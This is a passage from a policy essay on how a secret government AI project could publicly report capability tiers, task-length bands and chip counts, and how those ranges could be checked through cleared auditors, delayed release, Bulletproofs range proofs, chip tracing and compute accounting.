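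Alder would also have more reason than OpenAI to keep the evidence secret. OpenAI could describe Astra's newly found V8 flaws in general terms while reporting them to V8's maintainers. An intelligence agency might want the flaws left unpatched so it could use them. Without the evidence, the public would have to trust the judgment of the ministry or of outside auditors with access to the files.

A ministry could use precaution to hide progress. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, which is sensible preparation for a developer. But if Alder reported every model as High from the beginning as a precaution, outsiders could not tell when one actually reached that level.

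Parliament could require the ministry to report how it determined each tier and what the tier would have been under the previous definitions. An entry might read, "Cybersecurity: Critical, found by testing, under the January 2028 definitions; High under the previous definitions." If the ministry had only assumed the level, or had been unable to rule it out, the entry would have to say so. Rivals would learn slightly more from such an entry, but it would reveal no flaw, target or method. The ministry could no longer present a change in definitions as a new ability, or use one to hide a real improvement.

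### Numbers in place of tiers

In November 2026, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that they suggested basing these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

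A numerical limit is harder to reinterpret than a phrase such as "many hardened systems". But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A secret project would have the same problems, and most citizens wouldn't know what a perplexity of 8 meant for them.

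Task length is easier to understand. Evaluators time skilled people on a range of tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A project could report the result in bands that double, such as 1–2 hours, 2–4 hours, 4–8 hours, 8–16 hours and more than 16 hours. Each step up means the same thing, a doubling, unlike the step from High to Critical. If task length doubled every six months, the project would move up two bands a year until it reached the top one, and readers could see how fast it was improving.

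The top band is open-ended because the method stops working reliably for very long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems this way, calls its longest readings unreliable. Test sets contain few tasks that take a person days, because experts have to spend those days working on each one to establish its length. If a set has only five tasks longer than 16 hours, a model that completes two of them succeeds 40 percent of the time and one that completes three succeeds 60 percent of the time, so a single lucky attempt could move a model past the 50 percent mark. If a model completes all five, evaluators know that its limit is higher but have to guess how much higher.

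A government that reports "more than 16 hours" may therefore not know the exact figure, though it could also be concealing one it obtained with longer, secret tasks.

Task length can't replace tiers entirely, because it depends on the kind of work. A model that can do a day of ordinary programming might fail at an hour of laboratory planning, and most long tasks aren't dangerous. Alder could report its task length for software work alongside its cybersecurity tier, so the public would see how fast its models were improving and whether they had crossed a line parliament cared about. Rivals would see the pace too, so the ministry would have a fair argument for delaying the task-length figure by a year, as it does with training compute.

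## How a range can be checked without publishing the exact figure

Every figure in Alder's sample report would come from the ministry that runs Alder, but under section 1874 a company reports demands it received from someone else. If AT&T received 700 NSLs and published 0–499, the FBI's files would show that the range was false. The FBI might not object, since it may also want people to think that surveillance is rare, but AT&T couldn't rule out a judge or congressional committee comparing the two sets of records.

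A ministry that counts its own chips has the only complete records, but it might want to mislead in either direction. With 60,000 chips, it could publish a band of 100,000–999,999 to impress rivals, and with 2 million it could publish the same band to reassure them. A band therefore deserves less trust when a ministry publishes it about itself. The chipmaker and the electricity company have partial records, but they want the ministry's business and may have signed secrecy agreements.

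A government can make a band more believable by letting an outsider with a security clearance certify it, by releasing the exact figure later, or by sealing the figure cryptographically.

### Certification by a cleared outsider

An auditor, inspector general or legislative committee with clearance could see the exact figure and say publicly whether the band is right. Suppose a secret project has 140,000 chips and reports a band of 100,000–999,999. If the auditor only reads the ministry's inventory, she can certify that the band matches it, but she has to visit the project's sites to check that the inventory is accurate.

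She could pick 300 entries at random and look for those chips in the racks. If 1 percent of the entries were false, she would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This test catches invented chips but not hidden ones, because hidden chips aren't in the inventory. To find those, she has to start from delivery notes, power bills and the machines in front of her, and check that the inventory includes all the chips they indicate.

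US regulators already do something similar for dangerous germs and toxins through the Federal Select Agent program, which McKernon and colleagues cite as a precedent for their registry of AI models. Organisations tell the program which agents they handle and who has access, inspectors verify this information, and key staff undergo background checks.

The public also needs to know what the auditor checked. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026), from advocates of AI regulation and innovation, urged President Trump to publish the framework his government uses to review frontier AI systems. If the rules of a review are secret, outsiders learn very little from hearing that a system passed.

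### Releasing the exact figure later

The government can also promise to publish the exact figure on a fixed date, such as January 1, 2034, for the 2028 count. If the figure turned out to be 1.3 million, readers would know that the old band of 100,000–999,999 was false.

A ministry that lied about the band would probably lie about the exact figure too, so releasing the exact figure mostly shows whether the two statements agree. But by 2034, researchers might have budget papers, electricity bills and the memories of retired staff, and could use them to disprove a false claim of 900,000 chips more easily than a false band whose top is ten times its bottom.

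Training compute suits early release because it goes out of date quickly. If a project's compute grew fivefold a year, its figure from five years ago would be about 1/3,000 of the current one. A chip count could stay sensitive for longer, since an old total might still point to an undisclosed site. In both cases, a statute should set the release date. One president ordered the yearly reports on drone strikes, so the next could end them with another order.

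### Sealing the number

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The ministry seals its count when it publishes the band. It can't change the count afterwards, and nobody else can read it until the ministry opens the envelope. A range proof, which is a type of zero-knowledge proof, then shows that the sealed number lies inside the band without revealing anything else about it.

Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017), in *Bulletproofs*, designed a short range proof, mainly to show that hidden cryptocurrency payments aren't negative. With 140,000 chips, the method would work like this:

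1. The ministry picks a secret random number, *r*, and calculates C = 140,000 × G + *r* × H. G and H are two public points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve with a rule for adding its points together. The ministry publishes C, which is the commitment.
2. Anyone can subtract 100,000 × G from C without knowing the count. This gives a commitment to the count minus 100,000, which is 40,000. Anyone can also subtract C from 999,999 × G to get a commitment to 859,999. The count is inside the band as long as neither of these hidden numbers is negative.
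3. The ministry writes each hidden number in 32 binary digits. For example, 40,000 is 32,768 + 4,096 + 2,048 + 1,024 + 64, so five of its digits are 1 and the rest are 0. The ministry proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits give the right total, without revealing any of them.
4. Anyone can download C and the proof and check them with public software.

The random number *r* in the first step stops a rival from finding the count by running the formula on all 900,000 numbers in the band and seeing which one gives C. Every possible count fits C for some value of *r*, so C alone doesn't reveal the count, even to someone with unlimited computing power. The ministry has to guard *r* as carefully as the count, because a rival who stole *r* could test every number in the band.

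The third step catches a count outside the band. If the project had only 90,000 chips, subtracting 100,000 would give −10,000. But the arithmetic wraps around at an enormous number, as a clock does at 12, so −10,000 becomes a number about 78 decimal digits long. That number doesn't fit in 32 binary digits, so the ministry couldn't produce a valid proof.

To show that a digit *d* is 0 or 1, the ministry proves that *d* × (*d* − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. The method combines the equations for all 64 digits into one, using random multipliers that the ministry can't choose. If any digit is not 0 or 1, the combined equation almost certainly fails. The ministry then proves the combined equation in six rounds, each halving the list of numbers involved, so the proof stays short.

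In a test on a laptop processor, Bünz and colleagues' Bulletproofs software made a proof covering 64 binary digits in 29 milliseconds and checked it in 4 milliseconds. The proof was 675 bytes, about as much as a hundred words of text. Morais, Koens and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications*, judged Bulletproofs the most efficient of the designs they described. Bulletproofs also doesn't need a "trusted setup", in which somebody generates secret starting values and could use them to forge proofs. With such a setup, the public would have to trust whoever the government chose to run it.

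Bünz and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper had a "critical vulnerability" in its description of how to generate the random multipliers, so independent experts should review any software a government uses. The seal relies on the ministry being unable to work out how many times to add G to itself to reach H. A government with a powerful enough quantum computer could work this out and then open C to show any count it liked, although its rivals still couldn't read the true count.

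### What the proof adds

A ministry with 1.4 million chips could enter 140,000 and still produce a valid range proof, because the proof covers the number entered, not whether the ministry counted every chip. Kulshrestha and Mayer's method for counting Americans' messages likewise depends on honest lists. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to show that a hidden value is under a public cap, and its full title calls this problem the "source-integrity gap".

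A range proof alone adds almost nothing to a printed band, but it becomes useful when combined with the other checks. If the ministry publishes C in 2029, it has to reveal the same count and the same *r* in 2034, and anyone can put them into the formula to check whether they give C. The ministry therefore can't adjust the old count to fit evidence that has come out since.

The proof also helps when no auditor should know the total. Suppose the 140,000 chips are split among three sites, with 70,000, 45,000 and 25,000. A different auditor visits each site, checks the count and signs a commitment to it. Adding the three commitments together gives a commitment to the total, so anyone can combine them and use the proof to check that the total is inside the band. The public doesn't have to trust the ministry's addition, and no auditor learns more than one site's count. The number of commitments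 would reveal the number of sites, but the ministry could hide it by publishing ten and having auditors sign the seven extra ones as commitments to zero.

The ministry could also commit to its whole inventory before the auditor picks her 300 entries, so that it couldn't change the list after hearing which chips she wanted to see. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes commitments that lock a large set of data into a short fingerprint and let the data's owner reveal chosen parts later.

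### Looking for uncounted chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests detecting hidden chips by tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Suppose a chipmaker's records show that it delivered 200,000 chips to the government, but the inventory lists only 140,000. An auditor who traced 300 of the delivered chips would find about 90 missing from the inventory. She wouldn't find chips that the government had bought secretly through middlemen, because the records would list them as sales to someone else.

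At sites the auditor knows about, sensors can help show whether chips use more power than their declared work requires, in which case they may be doing other work as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar check called compute accounting, in which an auditor adds up all the declared and verified work and compares it with what the chips could have done. If the project's 140,000 chips were all H100s, they could do at most about 4.4 × 10^27 operations in a year in a 16-bit format. A project that declared only 5 × 10^26 would have to explain what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

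An honest report may not exactly match the amount of computation performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that a developer describes as 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. An auditor could easily mistake the difference for hidden work, but a difference of this size rarely matters when the figure is reported as an order-of-magnitude band.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and demand the data behind it, which would go to a secure facility for checking. They aim to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. This could make a compute figure more believable, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared second data centre.

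These methods are for governments that don't trust each other. An auditor from the project's own country could use simpler methods if the law let her enter any government building and read any purchase record. That access would probably help her find hidden chips more than better cryptography would.

### Audits that AI developers already face

The closest existing law is Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted in July 2026. From 2028, it requires companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

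The auditor checks whether the company has published a safety framework, followed it and met the Act's other disclosure rules. She doesn't have to count chips or verify training compute. She can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes, and the company must publish her report with any necessary redactions. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

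The Act wouldn't apply to a model that a federal agency trained itself, because it defines a developer as a "person" and its definition of "person" lists only nongovernmental bodies. The Act could still cover a large company that trained a model for the government. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the company could redact its documents to protect national security.

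President Trump and six AI companies then signed a voluntary agreement in September, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single testing method. Its commitments are for companies, so it doesn't require audits of projects the government runs itself, and it doesn't commit companies to reporting compute or chips in bands.

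### Cost, leaks and captured auditors

Cost is a weak objection to checking chip counts. At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $4.2 billion. Ten auditors paid $300,000 a year each would cost $3 million a year, less than a thousandth of the price of the chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, although equipping every cable at a large site would cost more.

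The computation required is a much stronger objection to cryptographic proofs of the training itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists a system that proves each training step followed declared privacy rules. It handles models of up to 11.2 million parameters and takes 0.34–8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core. Llama 3.1 405B is about 36,000 times as large as the largest of these models, so for now a government would have to rely on auditors to check a frontier project's training compute.

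Security officials would also worry that an auditor might leak what she saw or be recruited by a foreign service. Many engineers, builders and managers already know about a large project and pose the same risk, so a few auditors add little to it. But an auditor who visited every site would know more than most of those insiders, and dividing the sites among several auditors reduces that danger. Illinois lets companies restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on the premises, and a ministry could do the same. A rule that kept auditors out of a site would be harder to justify, because any uncounted chips would be there.

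An auditor may also become too friendly with the people she audits. Illinois forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the company can't tie her pay to the result. But the company still chooses her, and she may want to be hired again next year. An inspector general has a similar problem if the president can dismiss him.

For a state project, parliament could choose the auditors for a single fixed term and let opposition members with clearance read their full reports. An opposition member would then have both the secret evidence and a reason to challenge it, which no one in court had in Twitter's case, although she might exaggerate a minor error for political advantage. A fixed release date would give the auditors another reason to be careful, because the public would eventually see the number they had signed for.
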